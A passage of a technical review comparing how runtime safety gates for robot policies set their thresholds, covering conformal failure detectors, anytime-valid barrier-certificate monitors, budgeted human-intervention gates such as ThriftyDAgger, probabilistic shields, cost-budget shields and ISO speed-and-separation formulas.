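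*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* compares all three thresholds on three simulated and two real tasks, averaging the results over the tasks and over ten values of $\alpha$ from 1% to 10%. FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores exceed their thresholds. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful executions that trigger no alarm.

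| Threshold | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | First alarm, as a share of maximum length | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 59% | 13% | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Separate at each time | 91% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The band catches 13 percentage points more failures than the fixed threshold and raises the false alarm rate by three points. That suggests a real advantage, but its size is uncertain because a slightly lower fixed threshold would also have caught more failures. The band does not warn earlier on average, although the averages cover different sets of failures. Separate thresholds catch 19 points more failures than the band and cause 19 points more false alarms, but they warn much earlier. This matters a lot if the fallback only works before the robot has dropped something.

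Without the guarantee, false alarms can become very common. FIPER raised an alarm in 95% of successful executions when either of its two scores could trigger one by exceeding its own threshold.

The comparison also covers other scores, and for each it reports which combination of window and threshold did best on an accuracy measure that rewards early alarms. Of the seven detectors, four did best with a fixed threshold, three with separate thresholds and none with the band. These choices relied on the evaluation results, which an operator would not have in advance. Even so, they give little support to the idea that a threshold should normally vary with time.

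### A running total with a band

Xu and colleagues made a more direct comparison using STAC, an earlier detector that measures how much a policy's consecutive plans disagree and adds up the disagreement over the execution. STAC originally used a fixed threshold. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a band and tested both versions on four simulated tasks, each with the camera in its normal position and with the camera raised 10 cm during execution.

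The band led to earlier alarms in all eight cases. In the Square task, where a robot puts a square nut on a peg, the average alarm came at step 119 with the band and step 352 with the fixed threshold. Successful executions took 151 steps on average, so the fixed threshold's alarms came long after the robot should have finished. STAC's score is a running total, the kind of score on which a fixed threshold should do worst. This may be why the band made alarms earlier here but not in FIPER.

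Accuracy improved in only five of the eight cases. Xu and colleagues count 13 improvements out of 16 by combining accuracy with detection time. Their accuracy measure is also a problem. It is

$$
\beta \times \text{share of failures caught} + (1-\beta) \times \text{share of successes without an alarm},
$$

where $\beta$ is the share of executions that succeed. When most executions succeed, nearly all the weight is on catching failures. In the Square task with the normal camera, the policy succeeded 90% of the time, and the band raised accuracy from 0.38 to 0.76. A detector that raised an alarm at the first step of every execution would have scored 0.90, with the shortest possible detection time. The comparison therefore establishes that the band makes STAC respond earlier, but not that it beats a fixed threshold with the same false-alarm rate.

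### Evidence that stays valid whenever one looks

A conformal band needs a calibration set and covers only the time span recorded in that set. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) control false alarms without a calibration set. They start from a barrier certificate, a function $B$ of the robot's state $x$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If all three conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of $B$. A robot that starts at $B = 0.05$ therefore has at least a 95% chance of staying safe.

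When engineers learn $B$ from data, it may be wrong or stop being valid in new surroundings. The monitor checks during each execution whether $B$ still does not rise on average. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that $B$ will rise. The money after each step is

$$
W_{t+1} = W_t\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]\big), \qquad W_0 = 1 ,
$$

where the monitor chooses the stake $\lambda_t \ge 0$ before it observes the next state. The stake is at most $1/B(x_t)$, so $W$ cannot become negative. If the certificate is valid, no way of choosing stakes makes a profit on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that $W$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ to at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the monitor raises an alarm at $W = 20$. Because the bound covers the highest value that $W$ ever takes, an operator can check after every step and stop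 at any time without raising the false-alarm rate. This property is called anytime validity.

The stakes affect how quickly the monitor detects a problem. Suppose $B$ falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and then climbs to 0.4. With the largest allowed stake at every step, $W$ equals the current value of $B$ divided by its starting value, so it ends at 2. With a stake of zero during the fall and the largest allowed stake during the climb, $W$ would reach $0.4/0.02 = 20$ and the monitor would raise an alarm. Cao and colleagues approximate this by basing each stake on recent changes in $B$, with older changes counting less, and by setting the stake to zero when the recent trend is downward.

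They also tried a threshold for $W$ that changes over time. With $K$ the planned number of steps and $a$ a setting that the engineer chooses, it is

$$
\frac{a^{K-t}}{\alpha} .
$$

If $a$ is above 1, the threshold starts high and falls to $1/\alpha$, so a brief disturbance at the start is less likely to stop the robot. In the paper's default setting with $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold would fall from about 1,090 to 20 over 400 steps. If $a$ is below 1, the threshold starts low, so warnings come earlier, but the false-alarm bound rises. For example, a threshold that climbs from about 7.4 to 20 raises the bound from 5% to about 14%.

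Cao and colleagues prove that no schedule fixed in advance can avoid this drawback. If the threshold is below $1/\alpha$ at any step, the false alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ for some evidence process. Every schedule that keeps the general guarantee must therefore stay at or above the fixed threshold of $1/\alpha$, so it can reduce early alarms but never raise an alarm sooner.

In a test with a VLA policy, Cao and colleagues linked their monitors to a preset intervention. This reduced the number of unsafe executions, which shows that the alarms can come early enough to be useful. Evaluating the barrier and updating the monitor took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step. To judge the whole gate, an operator would also have to count the tasks that the interventions left unfinished.

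An alarm from this monitor means that the certificate no longer fits the observed motion, not that an accident is near. A robot can also approach an unsafe state without triggering an alarm if its motion still fits the certificate. The error bound applies to each execution separately, so an operator who wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in 100 executions can allow only 0.05% in each, which raises the alarm level for $W$ from 20 to 2,000.

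### When the recordings no longer match

The guarantee of a conformal band depends on new successful executions resembling the recorded ones. A VLA model gets new instructions all the time, so *SAFE* tests the band on tasks its detector has never seen. It trains the detector on successful and failed executions of other tasks and calibrates the band on further successes from those same tasks. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen $\alpha$ on two of five combinations of model and test environment and was higher on the other three. None of the competing detectors stayed close to it consistently either.

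New surroundings can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues found that bands from normal executions still worked well in simulation after the camera moved. On real two-armed robots, they replaced a flat towel with a crumpled one beside an unfamiliar spatula in one task, and a white or grey towel with a green one in another. With the old bands, some detectors flagged nearly every successful execution. Many of these successes were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures, though an operator who only needs the towel folded would probably still count them as successes.

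Recalibrating in the new setting helped, but it requires a new set of successes each time something changes. Two other possible remedies are correcting the error level during operation and using a score that responds less to harmless novelty. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* that unfamiliar input alone is not a reliable sign of failure in policies that can generalise. They measure how much several trained copies of the policy's action generator disagree, and report that overall failure detection accuracy is 8 percentage points higher than with existing methods.

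Thresholds tied to the clock also become less reliable when the timing of subtasks changes, even if their order stays the same. A robot that grasps an object on its second attempt is behind schedule from then on, so the gate compares its carrying movement with recordings of a later stage. In the Square task, moving the camera lengthened successful executions from 151 to 195 steps on average and raised the standard deviation from 20 to 60. At step 170, the gate would then often compare a robot that is still working with recordings of robots that had already finished. Engineers have to fill in the missing scores after short executions end, so the late part of the threshold may depend on very few real measurements. A fixed threshold avoids these problems, and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* recommends it for tasks that a policy can complete with several different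 timings.

A small calibration set limits how low a false-alarm rate any conformal threshold can guarantee. FIPER used ten successful executions for each real task. By the ranking rule, ten executions cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9.1%, so FIPER could not guarantee nine of the ten target rates $\alpha$ in its comparison on those tasks. Xu and colleagues had between 523 and 693 executions to set the band width for their main simulated policies, but some of their real-robot bands depended on only 12 to 18, fewer than the 19 that $\alpha = 5\%$ requires. When they varied $\alpha$ between 1% and 10% on the real robots, the results hardly changed, because with so few recordings the same execution often determined the threshold.

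### Good separation in hindsight

As the detector for the cabling task showed, a high AUROC measured after all executions have ended does not guarantee a usable threshold. One reason is that failures can last longer than successes. In LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks used in *SAFE*, an execution ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while failures run until the time limit. A detector that only counted steps would separate the two perfectly but could not predict anything. *SAFE* therefore cuts all executions of a task to the same length before computing AUROC. FIPER's experiments showed a similar effect with running totals, which were most accurate on tasks where failures lasted much longer than successes and raised alarms very late.

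The other reason is that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score doubles on a new task, AUROC stays high as long as failures still rank above successes, but nearly all the scores may then be above the old threshold. In *SAFE*, one version of the detector reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the unseen LIBERO tasks with the VLA model π0-FAST and only 0.72 with OpenVLA, yet its false-alarm rate stayed close to $\alpha$ with OpenVLA and exceeded it with π0-FAST. To find out whether a gate will raise few enough false alarms, an operator has to set the threshold first and then count alarms in new successful executions under the robot's working conditions.

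## Thresholds set from a budget of harm or of interventions

A conformal threshold limits how often the gate interrupts executions that would have succeeded. Many operators are instead limited by how much help is available, such as one person for a dozen robots, or by how much damage they will accept in a shift. Engineers can derive a threshold from either limit. When conditions get worse, a limit on calls for help raises the threshold, whereas a limit on harm should lower it.

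### A budget of calls for help

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains a robot policy with occasional human help. The policy first imitates recorded demonstrations. While it practises, a gate can call a person to take over by remote control, and the policy also learns from that person's corrections. The operator chooses a budget $\alpha$, the share of time steps at which the gate may call, and the method computes the gate's thresholds from it.

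The gate uses two scores. For novelty, Hoque and colleagues train five copies of the policy on different random samples of the human data. The copies propose similar actions in familiar states and different ones in unfamiliar states, so the novelty score is the variance of their proposals, averaged over the components of the action. For risk, they train a network $\hat{Q}$ to estimate the chance that the policy will complete the task after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with a small discount for later completion. The score is

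$$
\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s,a).
$$

Risk covers moments that are familiar but difficult, such as when a ring gets stuck against the side of the cylinder it should slide over.

The gate calls the person when either score exceeds its threshold. Each threshold is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of that score over the states the policy has visited so far. With $\alpha = 1\%$ and 5,000 such states, 50 risk scores lie above the risk threshold. The method recomputes the thresholds after every episode because the policy and its scores change during training. Only the order of the scores matters, so neither score has to be a calibrated probability. Separate thresholds determine when the person hands control back.

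### What the 2021 experiments found

Hoque and colleagues compared ThriftyDAgger with three earlier methods, mainly on a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger call for help when a network predicts that the robot's action differs too much from what a person would do. With HG-DAgger, a person watches throughout and decides when to take over. Each method had 10,000 training steps, and each policy then attempted the task 100 times without help.

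| Method | Interventions in training | Training steps under human control | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy with few calls, but that policy was also trained on the most human data. It learned from 6,840 human actions, about 1.6 times as many as HG-DAgger's policy, counting the 2,687 steps of recorded demonstrations that all four methods started with. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the extra data. The extra data can't explain all of the advantage, because a version without the novelty score had 2,555 training steps under human control and reached only 49%, less than HG-DAgger reached with 1,705.

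In a second simulated task, stacking blocks, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 52% of attempts and HG-DAgger in 56%. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10. When a person could still help after training, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 attempts at the ring task and all 15 at cable routing.

A study with ten participants gives better evidence that the method saves effort. Each participant supervised three simulated robots and played a memory card game whenever no robot needed help. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and participants found 33.0 pairs of cards, compared with 5.1 and 20.9 with LazyDAgger. Participants also performed fewer robot actions, 179 instead of 220.

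These comparisons change both the scores and how thresholds are set. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger used fixed thresholds, but on a different score. Hoque and colleagues did not test their own two scores with well-chosen fixed thresholds, so the results support the method as a whole rather than the budget specifically.

### A limit on calls is not a limit on work

In the ring task, with a budget of 1%, novelty triggered calls at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues consider both rates approximately within the budget. But either score can trigger a call, so two thresholds set at 1% can together produce a rate of up to 2%, even if new states resemble the old ones. If they don't, the rate can be higher. With the same 1% setting and number of steps, block stacking led to 153 calls, compared with 84 in the ring task.

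The budget also says nothing about how long each call lasts. In the ring task, the person controlled the robot for about 49 steps per call, or 42% of all training steps. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

$$
\text{burden} = \text{number of calls} \times (\text{switching time} + \text{steps per call}).
$$

They argue that limiting calls is enough if switching takes up most of the time. At 49 steps per call, switching would have to take much longer than 49 steps. An operator who pays by the hour would do better to limit the intervention rate, which is the share of steps under human control.

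### Easy days and hard days

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions a day, and a gate with a 1% budget sets its threshold from recent risk scores. On an easy day, five states are dangerous enough to justify a call for help. On a hard day, 50 are. The gate makes about ten calls each day, so five calls are unnecessary on the easy day and 40 dangerous states get no help on the hard day. With a suitable fixed threshold, the gate would have made five calls on the easy day and 50 on the hard day.

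ThriftyDAgger reacts more slowly than this because it sets its thresholds from all the states visited so far. A single difficult day adds little to a long record, so the thresholds barely change and calls increase at first. If the difficult conditions continue, their scores gradually make up more of the record and raise the thresholds, and the call rate falls back towards 1%.

Whether that is a mistake depends on why the budget exists. If the person really can answer only ten calls a day, the gate should save them for the ten states where help is worth most. In the cost formula for a single decision, scarcity adds an extra price $\mu$ to each intervention:

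$$
p > q + \frac{k+\mu}{L}.
$$

On a hard day, more states need help but the robot still has only ten calls, so $\mu$ rises and the robot has to accept more risk. On an easy day, the robot needs fewer than ten calls, so $\mu$ is zero and the gate doesn't have to use the rest. A maximum number of calls therefore makes more sense than a target rate. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could vary over time, with fewer calls at night, when fewer people are available, and more during training. Neither change responds directly to a hard day.

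A shared pool of helpers is more flexible because a robot in difficulty can get more help while the others are doing well. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulated 100 robots with ten supervisors, where each free supervisor goes to the waiting robot with the highest priority. It adapted ThriftyDAgger by combining its two scores into one priority. This did worse than a new rule that, after an initial period, ranks robots that can no longer continue first, then uncertain robots, then robots at risk. However, the simulation compared only priority rules and did not test a shared pool against a separate budget for each robot. It also assumed that supervisors can switch between robots without delay.

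### Later comparisons with ThriftyDAgger

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) object in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* that a preset intervention rate does not adjust as the policy becomes proficient. Their method, AIM, trains a score to predict when an expert would step in. With at most 2,000 steps of expert control, AIM's policies succeeded in 82% of simulated drives and 63% of attempts at a grid-world task, compared with 58% and 42% for ThriftyDAgger. Trained networks acted as the expert in both tests.

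AIM still uses the percentile rule, setting its threshold at the 95th percentile of its own scores in past states. In the driving test, the expert controlled a slightly larger share of the steps with AIM, 24% compared with 21%. The improvement there probably came from a score that was better at identifying when to call for help, not from a lower call rate.

In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) tested ThriftyDAgger with a VLA model on four real-robot tasks and found that it often called for help in executions that were going well. A target rate of calls per step makes this likely, because at a rate of 1%, an execution of 100 steps gets about one call on average, whether or not it needs help.

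Their own gate applies fixed thresholds to a network's estimates of task progress and calls for intervention when progress falls sharply or stalls. After two rounds of training, its policies succeeded more often than those from the gate with budget-based thresholds on three tasks (80% against 55%, 40% against 25%, and 90% against 80%) and less often on the fourth (45% against 50%). With 20 attempts per task, most of these differences could be due to chance. Still, fixed thresholds on a different score did at least as well overall as thresholds that follow a budget.

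### A limit on harm needs a memory

To limit total harm, a gate must account for the risk the robot has already taken. Suppose an operator accepts a 10% chance of an accident per execution, and the robot can take two shortcuts, each with a 7% chance. Either is acceptable alone, but the chance of an accident with both is $1 - 0.93^2 \approx 13.5\%$. A gate that evaluates each shortcut separately allows both. The gate in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable.

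*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate, even one that remembers past risk, can both keep every policy within such a limit and leave alone every policy that already respects it. In the paper's example, the robot reaches one of two places with equal probability, and each place offers an action that is certain to cause an accident. The limit is 50%. A policy that takes the bad action in only one place respects the limit, while a policy that takes it in both always has an accident. The gate observes only what happens in the place the robot has reached, not what the policy would have done in the other. To keep every policy within the limit, the gate must block the bad action in at least one place, so it interferes with a policy that takes the bad action only there and was already within the limit.

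Heck and colleagues therefore have the gate make an assumption about the paths it does not observe. An optimistic gate assumes the safest behaviour on those paths, tracks the extra risk taken on the observed path, and allows only the safest actions once that risk exceeds the limit. In their experiments, it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its safety guarantee is weak. A pessimistic gate assumes the worst behaviour on the unobserved paths and permits risk only after enough safe actions. It guarantees that risk stays within the limit, but in the experiments it was as restrictive as a gate that tolerates no risk.

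### Dividing the remaining budget

The problem of unobserved paths disappears if the limit applies to the cost that builds up during each execution, because the gate can simply keep a running total. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a gate of this kind, the Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS). Every action has a safety cost, which for driving rises as the car gets closer to other vehicles. Let $B$ be the budget for the execution, $C_t$ the cost so far, $T$ the number of steps and $t$ the number already completed. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the threshold is

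$$
\tau_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t}\; g_t, \qquad 0 < g_t \le 1.
$$

The fraction spreads the remaining budget evenly over the remaining steps. The context factor $g_t$ lowers the threshold when traffic is dense or its density is changing quickly. If the proposed action's cost exceeds $\tau_t$, the gate replaces the action with a fallback.

The table shows the threshold for a budget of 10 and 100 steps, with the context factor at 1.

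| What has happened so far | Budget left | Steps left | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 50 steps at a cost of 0.10 each | 5 | 50 | 0.10 |
| 50 steps at a cost of 0.05 each | 7.5 | 50 | 0.15 |
| 90 steps at no cost | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 99 steps at no cost | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The threshold stays the same if each action uses its full share of the budget, and rises if any action uses less. After 99 steps without cost, the last action may use the whole budget, which is a hundred times the first action's share. If an action's cost can never exceed 1, the gate blocks nothing in the last ten steps of such an execution.

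This holds in general. Let $R$ be the remaining budget and $n$ the number of steps left. If the next action costs at most $R/n$, then at least $R - R/n$ remains for $n-1$ steps, and

$$
\frac{R - R/n}{n-1} = \frac{R}{n}.
$$

The budget part of the threshold can therefore fall only if a fallback action exceeds the threshold. For example, if the robot uses 0.10 from the budget on each of 50 steps and then needs a fallback that uses 2, leaving 3 for the other 49 steps, the threshold drops to 0.061.

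Otherwise, any tightening has to come from the context factor. A factor of 0.5 in dense traffic halves the threshold at that moment, but any budget the robot saves as a result raises the threshold later. After 99 steps with no cost, the same factor would still allow the last action to have a cost of 5.

Tomashevskiy describes the opposite pattern, in which the gate is more permissive early in an execution and tightens once cost has accumulated. He also assumes that every state has a fallback within the threshold, and under that assumption the budget part cannot tighten.

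The total cost still stays within the budget, because no permitted action can use more than what remains. Tomashevskiy proves this on the assumption that the thresholds add up to no more than the budget. In the cost-free example they add up to about 51.9, so the theorem does not apply, although its conclusion is still true.

Engineers could prevent the late rise by capping the threshold at its starting value, $B/T$. But the budget part would then stay at 0.10 unless a fallback broke the limit, so the threshold would be fixed apart from the context factor. Carrying unused budget forward makes sense if the operator cares only about the total, as with wear on a gripper. It makes less sense for dangerous driving, since 99 safe steps do not make a near-collision on the 100th acceptable.

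The assumption about fallbacks is also demanding, because a car with vehicles close on every side may have no action within the threshold. In the simulations, CPSS then takes the available action with the lowest predicted proximity risk, which can still be too high. The budget also limits only the chosen safety cost, so even perfect enforcement does not directly bound the number of collisions.

### Four driving simulations

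Tomashevskiy tested CPSS on merging, motorway driving, crossing an intersection and following a racetrack, each at four levels of variation in traffic and surroundings. The same trained policy drove with and without the gate. CPSS reduced the average collision rate by 91.6%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The reductions for individual tasks ranged from 83.8% to 96.3%.

The detailed tables contain several oddities. In the merging task, the unguarded policy's collision rates at three levels (0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254) have nearly the same digits as its minimum distances at those levels (12.31, 19.92 and 25.41). Its collision rate also falls by almost 90% from the third level to the fourth, although conditions vary most at the fourth. With the gate, the collision rate equals the proximity risk at two levels, and one minimum distance is 0.124 while the other three are between 10.5 and 19.8. Across all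 four tasks, collision rate, proximity risk and minimum distance almost always have the same standard deviation, although they are different quantities. The main text also gives distances for the third level that the appendix lists under the fourth.

Some of these numbers look like copying errors. Leaving out the merging task changes the overall reduction only slightly, to about 93%, but the repeated standard deviations affect the other tasks too. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain until someone reruns the published code.

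Even if the tables are correct, they show only that this gate is better than no gate. Tomashevskiy did not test a fixed threshold with the same safety cost and fallback, and such a threshold might have prevented just as many collisions. He also did not report how often the gate intervened or how well the cars performed their tasks. A gate that replaced every action with the one that had the lowest proximity risk might also have produced few collisions, without any budget or adaptation.

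## Thresholds that follow the situation and past errors

The CPSS threshold depends mostly on the cost so far and the time left. A robot that works next to people also needs a rule that responds to their position and speed, and industrial robots already have one. Researchers have also built gates that adjust to the risk of the alternatives, the uncertainty of the estimates, or their own past errors.

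### Distance, speed and stopping time

A simple factory gate stops the robot when a person comes closer than a set distance. Speed and separation monitoring recalculates that distance from the current speeds. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, takes this method over from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 and puts the formulas in a binding annex. The robot must stay at least this far from the person:

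$$
S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r .
$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, $T_r$ is the system's reaction time, $T_s$ is the robot's stopping time and $S_s$ is the distance it covers while braking. $C$ is the distance a hand can reach in before the sensors detect it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

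*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a small arm: $v_h = 0.8$ m/s, $v_r = 0.3$ m/s, $T_r = 0.08$ s, $T_s = 0.15$ s, $C = 0.08$ m and 0.02 m for each position error. If the arm brakes evenly, it covers another 0.0225 m before it stops, so

$$
S_p = 0.184 + 0.024 + 0.0225 + 0.08 + 0.04 \approx 0.35 \text{ m}.
$$

Now suppose a larger robot moves at 1 m/s and needs 0.5 s to stop, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) quotes this walking speed from the standard ISO 13855. With the other values unchanged, the required distance is 1.38 m, including 0.93 m for the person's movement. When the robot is standing still, 0.25 m is enough, but a fixed limit would still have to be 1.38 m.

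The robot does not have to stop as soon as a person comes within 1.38 m. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the same condition to find the highest safe speed at the current distance $S$. If the robot brakes at a rate $a$ and $C$ now includes all the measurement margins, solving for the robot's speed gives

$$
v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(S - C)} - aT_r - v_h .
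$$

The larger robot could therefore continue at 0.54 m/s when the person was 0.8 m away and at 0.27 m/s when the person was 0.5 m away. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler version that reduces the speed linearly between an outer warning field and an inner protective field, where the robot stops.

In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the gate recalculated the safety distance around each link of a robot arm every 0.1 s. Protecting people this way made production take 11% longer than with no interventions, which was still faster than with a conventional method that slows the robot according to distance. The 11% doesn't measure how much time the gate saves over a fixed stop zone.

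The formula works because engineers can measure how long an industrial arm takes to stop. A humanoid robot's stopping time depends on its balance controller and on where the robot is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore uses the longest stopping time measured, so the distance is larger than most stops require.

### Comparing an action with the safest alternative

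A limit on risk can leave a robot with no permitted action, as when both continuing and stopping are dangerous. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoid this by comparing actions with one another. Their shield, a gate that removes risky actions before the policy chooses, uses a model of the surroundings to calculate each action's risk $p(a)$ over the next ten steps. With $q$ the risk of the safest action, it permits action $a$ if

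$$
\delta \, p(a) \le q, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p(a) \le \frac{q}{\delta}.
$$

At $\delta = 1$ the shield allows only the safest actions, and at $\delta = 0$ it blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, so the robot always has an allowed action.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines an absolute limit on risk with a relative one. The shield permits every action with a risk of at most 5%. If no action meets that limit, it permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. The table compares both shields with the cost rule for a single decision, $p \le q + k/L$, at $k/L = 0.05$.

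| Risk of the safest action | Highest risk allowed: ratio shield, $\delta = 0.5$ | Highest risk allowed: 2026 shield | Highest risk allowed: cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The ratio makes the shield strictest where the robot has a safe alternative and most permissive where every option is dangerous. The shield blocks an action with a one-in-a-million chance of harm if the safest action carries no risk, but permits one with a 60% chance if the safest action carries a 30% risk. A limit on the difference in risk is closer to what the costs justify.

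Both shields also assume that the robot will choose as safely as possible after the current action, so several permitted but poor choices in a row can add up to high risk. Jansen and colleagues let the shield lower $\delta$ when the agent stops making progress. This can free a stuck robot, but the robot then accepts more risk even though the danger has not changed.

They tested the shield on the game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. The shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84% in a small maze with one ghost, and from 1% to 7% in a larger one with three. With four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead did not stop the ghosts from surrounding it. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%. These results show that a shield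 can help, but not that a relative threshold works better than a fixed one, because the tests included no shield with a fixed limit.

The 2026 shield estimates the probabilities in its model from data, so they don't have to be specified beforehand. It counts the outcomes of each action and calculates a range for that action's risk. The range narrows as data accumulate. If the range is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a pessimistic shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower end and permits it.

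With the pessimistic version, recalculated every 1,000 episodes, the final policies violated safety in 8.3%, 4.5%, 3.6%, 0.0% and 3.9% of episodes in five simulated environments. The 8.3% was for a task in which an aircraft avoids another that changes altitude at random. In that task, the shield rarely found an action within the 5% limit and mostly fell back on its relative rule. More frequent updates did not reliably help. In an environment where an ant must get around a predator, recalculating every 250 episodes raised violations from 4.5% to 9.7%.

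The shield's look-ahead distance could matter more than its threshold. In one environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. Under the same 5% limit, it took the safe road with a look-ahead of 100 steps, but with 75 steps it took the dangerous road and had an accident in 40.1% of episodes.

### Adjusting how fast the robot may approach danger

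A shield permits or blocks an action, whereas a filter with a control barrier function can correct it slightly. The function $h(x)$ is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary of the safe region. The filter finds the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies

$$
\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -b\,h(x).
$$

If $h$ is the distance to an obstacle in metres and $b = 0.5$ per second, the robot may approach at 1 m/s from 2 m away, but only at 0.1 m/s from 0.2 m away. A smaller $b$ makes it slow down or turn earlier. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses such a filter for speed and separation monitoring, and calculates $h$ from the smallest predicted distance to the person during braking.

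Engineers usually fix $b$ in advance. Chen and Chandra (2026), in *Dynamic Control Barrier Function Regulation with Vision-Language Models*, adjust it with a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text. Their system, AlphaAdj, sends the model a camera image every half second and receives a collision risk $r$ between 0 and 1. It then sets

$$
b = b_{\min} + (b_{\max} - b_{\min})(1 - r)^{\gamma},
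$$

where $\gamma$ controls how strongly $b$ responds to the risk.

The model takes 695 milliseconds on average to answer, down from 1,482 before Chen and Chandra compressed it and shortened its output. Meanwhile, the robot updates its commands 60 times a second and, at its top speed of 0.5 m/s, moves about 35 cm. AlphaAdj therefore also calculates an upper limit on $b$ from the robot's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. It uses the lower of the model's value and this limit. If the model's latest answer is too old, it uses only a stricter version of the limit.

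Chen and Chandra tested four obstacle layouts in each of two simulated environments. AlphaAdj reached the goal in all eight cases without a collision. The highest fixed $b$ led to collisions in six cases, and AlphaAdj without the upper limit did so in two. The lowest fixed $b$ never caused a collision but failed to reach the goal in one case. AlphaAdj's paths were on average 3.21 m (18.5%) shorter than those with the lowest fixed $b$, and it arrived 1.27 s sooner.

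The path figure may include a failed run, in which the most cautious robot travelled 24.2 m without arriving. In the three warehouse layouts that both AlphaAdj and the cautious setting completed, AlphaAdj's paths were about 14% shorter. AlphaAdj also passed much closer to obstacles. Its smallest margin in one layout was 0.11 m, compared with 3.10 m for the cautious setting. Each layout was run 25 times, but the results give only one overall success or failure per layout, so they might not show a rare collision.

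The two fixed settings in the comparison were the lowest and highest. In a separate test on one layout, fixed values between them avoided collisions and were generally more efficient than the lowest, so a good middle value might have matched AlphaAdj on some layouts. The comparison also lacks a version that uses only the upper limit, without the vision-language model. AlphaAdj always uses the lower of the model's value and the upper limit, so a fresh answer from the model can only make the robot more cautious than the normal limit would. Much of the gain in speed over the lowest setting may therefore come from the limit's simple formula for distance and speed.

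### Allowing for uncertain estimates

A predicted risk of 20% is less reliable after 100 examples than after 10,000. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a safety margin that shrinks as data accumulate. Its controller predicts the chance that each possible action will soon lead to a safety violation and removes actions whose predicted risk is above a threshold $\tau$. If no actions remain, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

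With 95% confidence, their theory limits the true risk of a permitted action to $\tau + m_n$. In the simplest case, with $n$ independent examples,

$$
m_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}} .
$$

Engineers who want the true risk to stay below $\tau$ would therefore set the gate at $\tau - m_n$. For $\tau = 0.25$, this gives:

| Examples | Margin | Threshold for the predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.114 |
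| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.207 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.236 |

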